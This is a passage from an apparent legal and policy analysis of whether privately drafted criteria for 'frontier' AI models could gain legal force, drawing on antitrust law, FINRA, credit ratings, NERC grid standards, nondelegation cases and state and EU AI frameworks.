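The joint edits that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent the White House are probably protected as lobbying. The companies would lose that protection if they wrote the same threshold into their own authority's criteria, even if they hoped Congress would copy it later.

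AI criteria also differ from the standards in these cases because meeting them brings burdens as well as a label. A rival might complain that the authority had wrongly classified its model as frontier and scared off customers, or had wrongly left it out. Either complaint would be hard to win while the label had little value, because the plaintiff must show harm to competition, not just to itself. The plaintiff's case would be much stronger if insurers or large buyers required the authority's approval. The founders' market power would also matter, and together they would probably have a large share of most markets a court might define.

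The authority could reduce the damages it might face by qualifying under the 2004 Act, but three founders choosing benchmarks among themselves would not meet the Act's requirements of openness and balance. They would have to admit members with other interests, create an appeals process and decide by consensus. These changes would slow revisions, and the ability to revise quickly is a private body's main advantage.

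FINRA, the model for the authority, has legal protection that the authority would lack. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim after the exchange cut off two brokers' telephone links to its members without a hearing. No federal agency had the power to review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust claims because the Securities and Exchange Commission had direct power over them and actively supervised them. An AI authority without federal oversight would be closer to the exchange in *Silver*, and so more exposed to antitrust claims.

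### What officials and companies said in 2026

Companies have had less official guidance than usual. According to aicentral, the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, asked for suggestions for a replacement in early 2026 and had not issued one by July. Eichelberger's *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says* (2026) reports that in March Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, called clear and stable guidance critical to enforcement. The next month, a journalist asked Assefi about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's joint effort to stop Chinese companies from replicating their work. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that he would not discuss it but was open to "creative solutions", provided the department could still stop unlawful collaboration.

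On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow frontier development until safety research caught up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined the call the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm considers agreements to slow development a significant risk under the Sherman Act and thinks existing protections for joint research only partly cover them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown.

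Officials did not welcome the idea of an antitrust exemption, judging by the responses collected in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the Justice Department's antitrust work, suggested that existing law left enough room for safety cooperation and offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, also saw no need for an exemption, because antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security.

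Some outside commentators agree. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have several lawful ways to work together on safety. The matter was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether coordinated slowdowns needed special protection.

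Most of these statements concern an agreement to slow down, which carries more antitrust risk than an agreement on how to define a frontier model. But they offer limited comfort to a standards body. Woodward alluded to a 2014 cybersecurity policy statement, which reassured competitors that they could share technical information about threats. According to Mondaq, discussions of technical standards and model capabilities come closer to violating antitrust law, and coverage criteria involve both.

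Before adopting their criteria, the founders could describe them to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter might persuade a judge but would not bind one, and private plaintiffs could still sue. According to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), one plaintiff has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow development, filing *Buist v. Anthropic* on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay.

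Informal encouragement from the White House, such as its reported request for an industry agreement or Trump's signature on the September accord, would not give the founders antitrust immunity either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court answered that only Congress could grant that immunity.

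## How industry standards have become law

Legislatures, agencies and courts have turned privately written standards into law for more than a century, though White House encouragement cannot give a private threshold legal force. These institutions have usually adopted the standards' technical duties but decided for themselves who must follow them. Electricity is an exception because a private body also drafted the threshold for who is covered.

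### Six routes from standard to law

| Route | How the standard becomes binding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | A law names the standard, and everyone the law covers must follow it | State boiler laws |
| Official recognition of a private body | A law attaches consequences to the decisions of any body the government recognises | Credit ratings in financial rules |
| Agency approval | A private body writes rules, and an agency approves them before they bind the industry | FINRA's rules for brokers |
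| Safe harbour | Following the standard counts as meeting a broader legal duty | Children's websites in the US can follow industry privacy guidelines that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has approved |
| Evidence of reasonable care | A court compares a defendant's conduct with the standard | Negligence lawsuits |
| Enforcement of public promises | A company says it follows the standard, and an agency treats a breach as deception | FTC cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow a transatlantic privacy scheme |

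A US federal rule that incorporates a standard by reference can incorporate only a specific edition, and that edition remains the law until the agency amends its rule. Some state courts have struck down laws that adopted future editions in advance, because those laws gave legislative power to a private group. If an AI law incorporated a list of benchmarks, the standards body could replace a saturated benchmark within three months, but the law would still require the old one until it was amended.

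Courts can find that an industry's standard falls short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court thought the whole industry might have been too slow to adopt them. A developer could therefore follow every guideline of an AI standards body and still lose a negligence case.

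A negligence case also needs no coverage threshold. If a small developer's model causes harm, the court can ask whether a careful company would have run the standards body's tests, even if the body had exempted that model.

### Boilers

Boiler explosions were common in the nineteenth century. In March 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. After another factory explosion the next year, Massachusetts created a board to write boiler rules, and Ohio adopted similar rules in 1911. Other states and cities had their own requirements, so a manufacturer might have to change a boiler's design for each market.

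The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 to write a uniform boiler code. Its members came from boiler making, steel, insurance and universities. They completed the first edition in 1914, and the industry then lobbied states to adopt it. In 1919 the states' chief inspectors formed a national board, which made it easier to sell a boiler in one state after it was inspected in another. By 1982, 46 states had adopted the code.

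ASME could not make anyone follow its boiler code. State legislatures and agencies gave the code legal force by incorporating it by reference, and state inspectors enforced it. States also decide which boilers the law covers, and many exempt those in private homes. The code has some thresholds of its own, such as the steam pressure of 15 pounds per square inch above which its section on power boilers applies, and many states use the same figure. But a state can change that figure or add an exemption without ASME's consent.

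In the *Hydrolevel* case, a manufacturer misused an interpretation of the code against a competitor. The adopted text also went out of date. For decades, federal workplace safety rules cited a 1968 edition of part of the code.

Access to the text caused a further dispute. Standards bodies often fund their work by selling copies, so people had to buy a standard to find out what the law required. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that a nonprofit could post incorporated standards online for free. Secret AI benchmarks would make this problem worse, because developers could not even buy a copy of the test.

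### Stockbrokers

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, after the crash of 1929. The same law relied on stock exchanges to police their own members, but thousands of dealers traded outside the exchanges, and the SEC had too few staff to supervise them all. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form associations that would write and enforce their own rules under SEC oversight. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under the act in 1939.

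Membership was voluntary, but the Act let the association bar its members from giving outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. A firm that stayed out would have trouble making money from selling new securities, so the association's rules were in practice law for much of the industry.

Congress strengthened the system in stages. In 1975 it required the NASD to get SEC approval before making most rule changes, and let the SEC amend the NASD's rules. In 1983 it required nearly all brokers who dealt with the public outside an exchange to join the NASD. The NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

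The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as someone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others, and the SEC and the courts settle doubtful cases. FINRA can reject an applicant, but the SEC can review the decision. Hassabis's proposed AI body is modeled on FINRA, which does not decide who counts as a broker, but it would choose the benchmarks that make a developer a "Frontier Lab".

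The NASD's worst failure came in Nasdaq, a market it ran itself. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that dealers had too much influence over the NASD, which had failed to police them. The NASD separated its regulatory work from its work running the market and agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

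The SEC had supervised the NASD for more than half a century when two academics used public price data to expose the pattern. An AI standards body would need to publish enough data for outsiders to do the same, even if a federal agency supervised it.

### Credit ratings

After many brokerages failed around 1970, the SEC wanted every firm to keep enough capital to survive a fall in the value of its investments. It needed a simple way to tell safe bonds from risky ones. In 1975 it let brokers hold less capital against bonds with high ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". SEC staff recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

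Bank regulators had used ratings since the 1930s, but the 1975 rule gave other regulators a convenient term to borrow. Over the next three decades, ratings came to affect what money market funds could buy and how much capital some banks and insurers had to hold. The rating agencies wrote their own methods and could change them without government approval.

Government decided which financial firms the rules covered and which rating agencies counted. Those agencies' ratings then determined how the rules treated each bond. Credit ratings are therefore a close precedent for a benchmark threshold based on a private capability index, because a private organisation's score would determine a model's legal status.

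The system had two faults from early on. The SEC did not define "nationally recognized", and a new agency could hardly become nationally recognized while the rules required investors to use its competitors. The bigger problem was that companies selling bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds. According to the federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its highest rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year.

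The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings and find other measures of creditworthiness. The SEC changed its capital rule for brokers in 2013 and its rule for money market funds in 2015, but did not remove the last references to ratings from its rules until 2023. Congress also told the SEC to study a system in which an independent board would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The SEC never adopted such a system, so bond issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

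Removing the ratings took 13 years because so many rules depended on them. A legislature that cites a private AI index could have similar trouble removing it if other laws copy the citation, as American states copied the figure of 10^26 operations.

### Electricity

Electric grid regulation is the best precedent for giving private eligibility criteria legal force. In November 1965, a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Utilities responded by founding what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968. NERC wrote operating standards but relied on peer pressure to enforce them.

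On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees. The alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy had failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the situation was. The blackout spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An official task force from the two countries found that FirstEnergy and others had violated NERC's voluntary standards. The first of its 46 recommendations was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

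Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The system works as follows:

1. NERC drafts a standard with industry experts and puts it to a vote of industry participants.
2. NERC's board adopts the standard and sends it to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the federal regulator.
3. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It can order NERC to address a particular problem, but it does not write the standard itself.
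4. NERC enforces approved standards under FERC's oversight, and FERC can also enforce them independently. The 2005 law allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had proposed, and they took effect that June.

#### Who counted as part of the grid

The 2005 law applies to the "bulk-power system", which it defines broadly as the facilities needed to operate an interconnected transmission network. The definition excludes local distribution, the lower-voltage lines that bring power to homes and businesses. NERC's standards use their own term, the "bulk electric system". NERC's definition of that term is a coverage threshold, because it generally determines whether most of the mandatory standards apply to a transmission line.

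Its original definition covered equipment "generally operated at voltages of 100 kV or higher" (100,000 volts). It generally left out radial lines, which carry power from a single source to customers, and let each regional reliability organisation define the system in its own area. FERC accepted the definition in 2007 for an initial period but warned that it might leave gaps.

Most regions used 100 kV as a general guide. The Northeast Power Coordinating Council, which covers New York, New England and part of Canada, used an impact test instead. Engineers simulated a severe fault at one point on the network and checked whether it would cause significant harm outside the "local area". If it did not, the equipment at that point could fall outside the definition.

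This test was based on consequences, which matter more than voltage. But its result depended heavily on the vague term "local area", as FERC's *Revision to Electric Reliability Organization Definition of Bulk Electric System* (2010) explains. A company that defined the area broadly could keep the simulated damage inside it and so exempt its equipment from the mandatory rules. A neighbour with identical equipment but a smaller "local area" would be covered.

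The results were inconsistent. The Northeast's list left out most of New York's 115 kV and 138 kV transmission facilities and about seven at higher voltages, including some connected to nuclear plants. One grid operator classified a 345 kV line between New York and New England as part of the bulk electric system, but the other did not. Two 115 kV lines stopped being covered where they crossed into the Northeast's region.

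These gaps also limited what regulators could do after an accident. In June 2007, failures on 138 kV lines in New York cut off about 137,000 customers. FERC and NERC could not order the owner to fix the cause because the region's definition excluded the lines. In February 2008, a fault on a 138 kV facility in Florida set off a much larger blackout. That equipment was covered, and the utility adopted plans to prevent a repeat.

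#### The 100-kilovolt line

In November 2010 FERC ordered NERC to revise the definition. FERC recommended covering everything operated at or above 100 kV except radial lines, with a way to exempt equipment that the network did not need. NERC could propose an alternative that worked at least as well. FERC repeated this offer in March 2011, when it refused to reconsider the order (Morgan Lewis, 2011). In that decision, it also described the 100 kV figure as a "first step or proxy".

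The proposal had drawn more than 80 comments, many of them hostile. The main objections resemble those to a compute threshold:

- **Voltage is a poor proxy.** New York's utility regulator argued that some high-voltage lines in New York City only served local customers. The statute covers equipment because of what it does, and opponents thought the definition should too.
- **The benefit was unproven.** The Northeast estimated that compliance would cost $280 million. Critics pointed out that the Florida blackout had happened in a region that already used 100 kV.
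- **Companies would avoid the line.** Utilities might build below 100 kV to escape the rules, which could make the grid less capable. Small utilities might also give up backup connections so that their lines remained radial.
- **The wrong body was deciding.** NERC agreed that definitions should be more consistent but objected to the regulator dictating the answer to its technical experts.

FERC's reply to the second objection was only partly convincing. The Florida case showed that regulators can demand improvements after a blackout if the equipment is covered, but not that a 100 kV threshold prevents blackouts. FERC also said that counting a line's operating voltage, rather than the voltage it was built for, would help prevent avoidance. But owners still had an incentive to build and operate lines at 69 kV.

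FERC chose voltage, a cruder measure of importance, because regulators could apply it in the same way everywhere and check the result. It did not claim that voltage was a perfect measure, but it told NERC that any alternative had to be "consistent, repeatable, and verifiable". A capability benchmark should meet the same requirement. If the developer can choose the testing conditions, as utilities could choose the "local area", a test of the relevant capability can still give the wrong result.

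NERC submitted its revised definition in January 2012, and FERC approved it that December. According to FERC's *Revisions to Electric Reliability Organization Definition of Bulk Electric System* (2013), which upheld the approval, it has these parts:

- a general rule that covers transmission equipment operated at 100 kV or more;
- listed inclusions and exclusions for common cases, such as generators, radial systems and local networks;
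- a procedure in which NERC can add or remove individual pieces of equipment;
- a separate procedure in which FERC decides whether equipment is local distribution;
- a power for FERC to add equipment below 100 kV after public notice and comment.

A company near the threshold can therefore predict whether the rules will apply to it, and officials can still regulate dangerous equipment below the threshold. The EU's AI Act has a similar structure, with a presumption based on a numerical threshold, a right to rebut that presumption, and a power to designate models. The American AI laws have a numerical threshold but no right of rebuttal or power to designate models.

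New York objected that the owner of a local line now had to prove that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had no authority over it. FERC rejected the objection, and a federal appeals court upheld its orders in 2015. The new definition took effect in July 2014, more than seven years after FERC first warned about gaps, and owners of newly covered equipment had until 2016 to comply.

#### When the equipment changed

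The definition soon needed changing again because it covered most solar and wind farms only if their combined capacity exceeded 75 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit roughly comparable to megawatts. As these plants multiplied, groups of them sometimes shut down together after a fault elsewhere on the grid, so plants too small to matter alone could contribute to a serious problem. In 2022, FERC told NERC to bring more of them under its rules. NERC's new registration criteria cover plants of 20 MVA or more that connect at 60 kV or above.

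On 16 July 2026, FERC gave NERC until the end of the year to file new standards for data centres and criteria for registering their operators. National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026) explains that NERC had documented several disturbances that large computing facilities had caused or made worse. These facilities can change their electricity demand almost instantly. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reports that the order turned NERC's own voluntary schedule into a federal requirement.

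NERC traditionally regulated companies that generate or transmit electricity, not their customers. But the 2005 law gives FERC authority over "all users, owners and operators" of the bulk-power system, as National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) points out. Congress wrote the law broadly enough for NERC to propose covering a new kind of company without another statute.

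*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the draft rules would cover computing facilities of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kV or more. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). That was about four months after the order, much faster than the work on the 100 kV definition. A fixed deadline and the work on large facilities that NERC had begun in 2024 probably helped.

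The private drafting process has also delayed safety rules. In 2010 FERC told NERC to change its procedures because the industry's voters could block a standard that FERC had ordered. After a cold spell in 2011, NERC and FERC staff recommended that power plants in the southern United States protect their equipment from freezing. NERC still had no mandatory standard for this in February 2021, when a winter storm left millions of Texans without power and more than 200 people died. A government that leaves drafting to industry needs a way to act if industry delays or blocks a standard.

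### Voluntary AI frameworks in state and European law

AI companies' voluntary practices became law much faster than utilities' did. In frontier safety policies, companies set out how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces these policies to an idea METR introduced in 2023. The first policy appeared that September.

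Sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. METR found that the policies had much in common but were far from identical:

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards when releasing a model | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights from theft | 11 |
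| Capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a planned release | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |

California's SB 53 made it compulsory for large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A future industry body's guidelines could therefore have some legal effect in California without new legislation.

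The law lets each company decide most of its framework's content. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. The law also doesn't require developers to name conditions for stopping development, although eight of the twelve voluntary policies did so. But a company that breaks its current framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

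The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* is named after this approach, in which companies design their own practices and government bodies check the companies' claims about them. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The approach makes sense when companies know much more about the technology than officials do, but it does little about a company that writes a weak framework and follows it.

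Europe used a form of safe harbour. The AI Act sets general duties for models with systemic risk, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show that their own methods are good enough.

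The code's capability tiers closely resemble the thresholds in the voluntary policies. According to METR, signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, mainly by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Three of the twelve policies that METR reviewed had no capability thresholds, so the code would require more of those companies than they had volunteered.

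### Could the FTC enforce the Joint Commitment?

No statute backs the Joint Commitment, but Londono argues that the FTC could enforce it under the federal ban on deceptive business practices. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung 2026) explains that deceptive practices include misrepresentations, omissions and other conduct that misleads reasonable consumers to their detriment.

The FTC would first have to show that the signatories made a promise. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord says what companies "should" do, which sounds more like an opinion. But The Tribune quotes a later sentence in which the signatories say each of their companies is "committed to doing this", which is much harder to dismiss as an opinion.

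The FTC would have to show that a company misled people. This would be fairly easy if the company had no external auditor or no independent board committee to oversee safety. Proving that its internal controls were not "robust" would be much harder, since the accord sets no measure for that word. Because the accord does not define a frontier model, a signatory could also argue that its promise did not cover a particular model.

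Another requirement is that the promise mattered to customers. Most people probably don't choose a chatbot because of its developer's audit committee, but The Tribune reports that the accord describes the four layers of controls and audits as a way to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. The FTC could use this description as evidence that the companies expected customers to rely on the promise.

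Even if the FTC wins a case, it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order.

The administration has sent mixed signals about whether it would bring such a case. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. President Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but not the FTC. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, dismissed the accord and called on Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

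Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false claims about them. The FTC is also investigating several leading AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is vice-chair of a White House task force on how existing liability laws apply to AI.

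The legal argument is good enough to deter a signatory from ignoring the accord completely.

### Has a private coverage test become law?

Privately written duties can become law in AI, as happened with those in safety frameworks. That does not establish whether governments have also adopted a coverage threshold written by industry.

| Instrument | Duties that came from industry practice | Who wrote the coverage threshold |
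|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 executive order | Safety testing, which seven companies had promised that July | Federal government |
| California SB 53 | Publishing and following a safety framework | Legislature, using the 10^26 figure from Biden's order |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Capability tiers linked to safeguards | EU legislators, with a power for the Commission to designate models |
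| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Voluntary access for testing before release | NSA director, using a classified benchmark |

The 2023 order kept the idea of safety testing from the companies' earlier commitments to the White House but changed how covered models were defined. The commitments applied to models more powerful than the leading ones at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the order used a compute threshold. SB 53 likewise adopted the safety frameworks promised at Seoul but not the Seoul text's capability-based description of frontier AI.

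The EU's wording comes closer to an industry definition. The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, much as the Frontier Model Forum had done in July 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation. Legislators may not have copied the Forum, since governments and researchers were using such phrases too. Which models meet the EU definition depends mostly on the presumption at 10^25 FLOP and the designation procedure, neither of which came from the Forum.

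Executive Order 14409 is the hardest case to check. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google suggested edits to the unpublished review framework. Those edits may affect which models the government reviews, but there is no public evidence that the companies wrote the benchmark.

SB 53 gives legal force to one kind of private threshold. A large developer decides which capabilities would make its model a catastrophic risk, and must then follow the framework that contains those thresholds. This requirement applies only to developers that meet the legislature's compute and revenue tests, so a company can influence how it must treat a dangerous model but not whether the law covers it.

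No known AI law has adopted private eligibility criteria as its coverage threshold. One reason is that legislators had no comparable criteria to copy. Companies had been publishing safety frameworks for two years before SB 53 passed, but the industry has never published a set of benchmarks with cut-off scores. Anthropic's proposed thresholds are public and specific enough for a statute, but no legislature has enacted them.

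The first privately drafted coverage threshold to bind AI companies may come from the electricity industry. If FERC approves NERC's proposal as Walton described it, an AI company that operates a 60-megawatt data centre connected at 138 kV will have to follow reliability standards, whatever models it trains there.

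## Drafting a definition that combines public and private criteria

An industry body can revise a benchmark faster than a legislature can, but only a public authority can give it legal force. A definition can have both advantages if a private body proposes the tests and a government agency adopts them. In the United States, constitutional law limits how much of that decision the private body can make.

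### How much a private body may decide

In American law, the private nondelegation doctrine prevents the government from handing its power to regulate to private parties. The doctrine matters only when a law gives private criteria some force, so a purely voluntary authority can publish any benchmarks it likes, subject to antitrust law.

The two leading cases are about coal. A 1935 law let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with miners' representatives, set maximum hours and minimum wages for the whole industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would regulate. Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal agency could approve, reject or change.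 The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

Making the private body part of the government may not solve the problem. In 2008 Congress gave Amtrak, the national passenger railway, and the Federal Railroad Administration joint authority to set punctuality standards, according to Justia's *Dep’t of Transp. v. Ass’n of Am. Railroads* (2015). Freight companies own most of the track Amtrak uses, and they could owe damages if they delayed its trains. They sued, and a federal appeals court agreed that Amtrak was a private corporation that could not regulate them. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside 9–0 and sent the case back, holding that Amtrak counted as a governmental entity for this purpose, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads*.

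The freight companies then won on a different ground. The D.C. Circuit (2016) held that letting an economically self-interested body regulate its competitors violates due process, even if that body belongs to the government. The 2008 law had let an arbitrator settle disagreements about the standards, so the standards Amtrak wanted could take effect over the agency's objection. In 2018 the court removed the arbitration clause, and no standard could then take effect without the approval of a neutral federal agency (Justia, *Association of American Railroads v. DOT*, 2018). If Congress chartered an AI authority as a government corporation but left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in control of it, a rival developer could make the same argument as the freight companies.

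A court has also limited the power of FINRA, the usual model for an AI standards body. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a broker challenged FINRA's power to expel it before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business almost at once, so a later review might have come too late. The D.C. Circuit found that the broker was likely to win on this point and barred FINRA from expelling it before the SEC had a chance to review the case. The court did not restrict FINRA's other powers.

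#### The 2025 decision

The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is the most useful case for a drafter. Phone companies pay into a federal fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Each quarter a private nonprofit estimates how much the fund will need. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reviews the estimate, changes it if necessary, and sets the rate phone companies pay. The Court upheld the system because the FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and makes the final decision.

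The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court replied that it was enough for the recommendations to need the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An agency that accepted every benchmark an industry body proposed would therefore probably satisfy the Constitution. If a legislature wants the agency to examine the proposals properly, it has to require this.

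The Supreme Court also held that courts should judge Congress's grant of power to the FCC separately from the FCC's reliance on a private company. A lower court had thought the two could be unlawful together even if each was lawful alone, a theory that would have threatened any combined definition.

#### What horse racing adds

Congress has already tried to copy FINRA in another industry. In 2020 it passed a law creating a private authority to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under FTC oversight. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress responded by letting the FTC repeal, add to or change them, and the article says all three appeals courts to consider the amended rule-making system have accepted it.

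The federal appeals courts disagree about enforcement. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits think the FTC's power over the rules gives it enough control over the authority's investigations and fines. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled in June that *Consumers' Research* did not change its earlier view that the enforcement system is unconstitutional. It reasoned that the FTC reviews a penalty only after the authority has used its powers. The SEC, by contrast, can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors and end its registration. By July the dispute was on its way to the Supreme Court.

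Under the working rule from these cases, a private body may propose or advise, but a public authority must be able to decide. The arrangement is safest when the authority can rewrite a proposal as well as reject it, and decides before anyone has to comply.

| Design for an AI threshold | Likely result in a US court |
|---|---|
| A law covers any model that meets whatever benchmarks an industry body publishes | Probably invalid under *Carter Coal* |
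| The body proposes benchmarks, and an agency can adopt, change or reject them | Valid under *Sunshine Anthracite* and *Consumers' Research* |
| The body proposes benchmarks, and an agency can only accept or return them | Less certain; courts accepted the racing rules after the FTC gained power to change them |
| The body declares a model covered, and an agency reviews this afterwards | Uncertain, given *Alpine* and the racing cases |
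| The agency declares a model covered, using tests the body proposed | Probably valid |

State legislatures also need to check their own constitutions, some of which limit the delegation of power to private bodies more strictly than the federal Constitution does. In 1997, for example, the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that charged cotton growers fees to fund boll weevil eradication.

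### Dated standards and public access

A law should adopt a dated version of a private standard, such as "the benchmark list of 1 March 2027", rather than "the benchmark list as amended". The public authority then chooses text it can read, and developers can see which test applies to them. An open-ended reference would let a private committee vote to change who is covered, which is close to what the Court rejected in *Carter Coal*.

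The drawback is that an agency would have to adopt new lists often, because benchmarks saturate. The phone subsidy fund shows that this is possible, since the FCC has approved the nonprofit's figures every quarter for almost three decades. The nonprofit submits its estimate of expenses at least 60 days before each quarter and its revenue figures at least 30 days before. The FCC then publishes the rate and, as the Supreme Court described, has 14 days to change it.

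The comparison is imperfect because the nonprofit mostly adds up revenue and estimates costs under the FCC's rules, and it is not allowed to make policy. Choosing a benchmark is partly a policy decision, since someone has to decide which skills matter and how much of them is too much. The agency could sensibly settle those questions in a rule that it revises perhaps once a year. The private body could propose replacement tests of the same skills every quarter, and the agency could approve them through a shorter procedure. The statute should expressly provide for that procedure, because ordinary notice and comment could take longer than the benchmark stays useful.

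#### Who can read the standard

US federal rules require an incorporated standard to be "reasonably available" to the people it affects, but those people may have to pay for it. In 2023, an appeals court let a nonprofit post incorporated standards online. It based the ruling on fair use, an exception to copyright for certain purposes. The standards remained under copyright, so a company that sold its own copies could still be sued.

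In a similar dispute in the European Union, two nonprofits asked the European Commission for copies of four standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the nonprofits. It held that these standards formed part of EU law because of their legal effects, so the public had an overriding interest in seeing them. The court did not decide whether copyright could protect them. ISO and IEC, the international bodies whose texts many European standards reproduce, later sued over the Commission's release of standards.

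An AI law can avoid most of this by requiring the industry body to give the agency a free licence to publish anything it proposes. The agency can then print the adopted criteria in full in its own rule. Selling copies would also matter less to an AI standards body if developers paid for its work.

### The drafter's choices

#### Model or company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, and expect this group to change more slowly than the models do.

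A strong argument for rules about developers is that rules about models would miss some dangers. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each far below a compute threshold. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one can carry out long tasks by itself and the other contains more information about biological weapons.

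A law that covers companies rather than individual models also avoids arguments about when an update becomes a new model. It could require each developer to report any major new capabilities at regular intervals, rather than for each new model, with an extra report before a major decision.

One objection to company tests is that a small firm may build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could happen if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and admit that they have no very good answer. They think a law for the largest developers would still be necessary, and suggest heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to abandon company tests altogether, but it doesn't help a legislature decide how to treat the open-weight lab in the worked example, which would never spend $1 billion.

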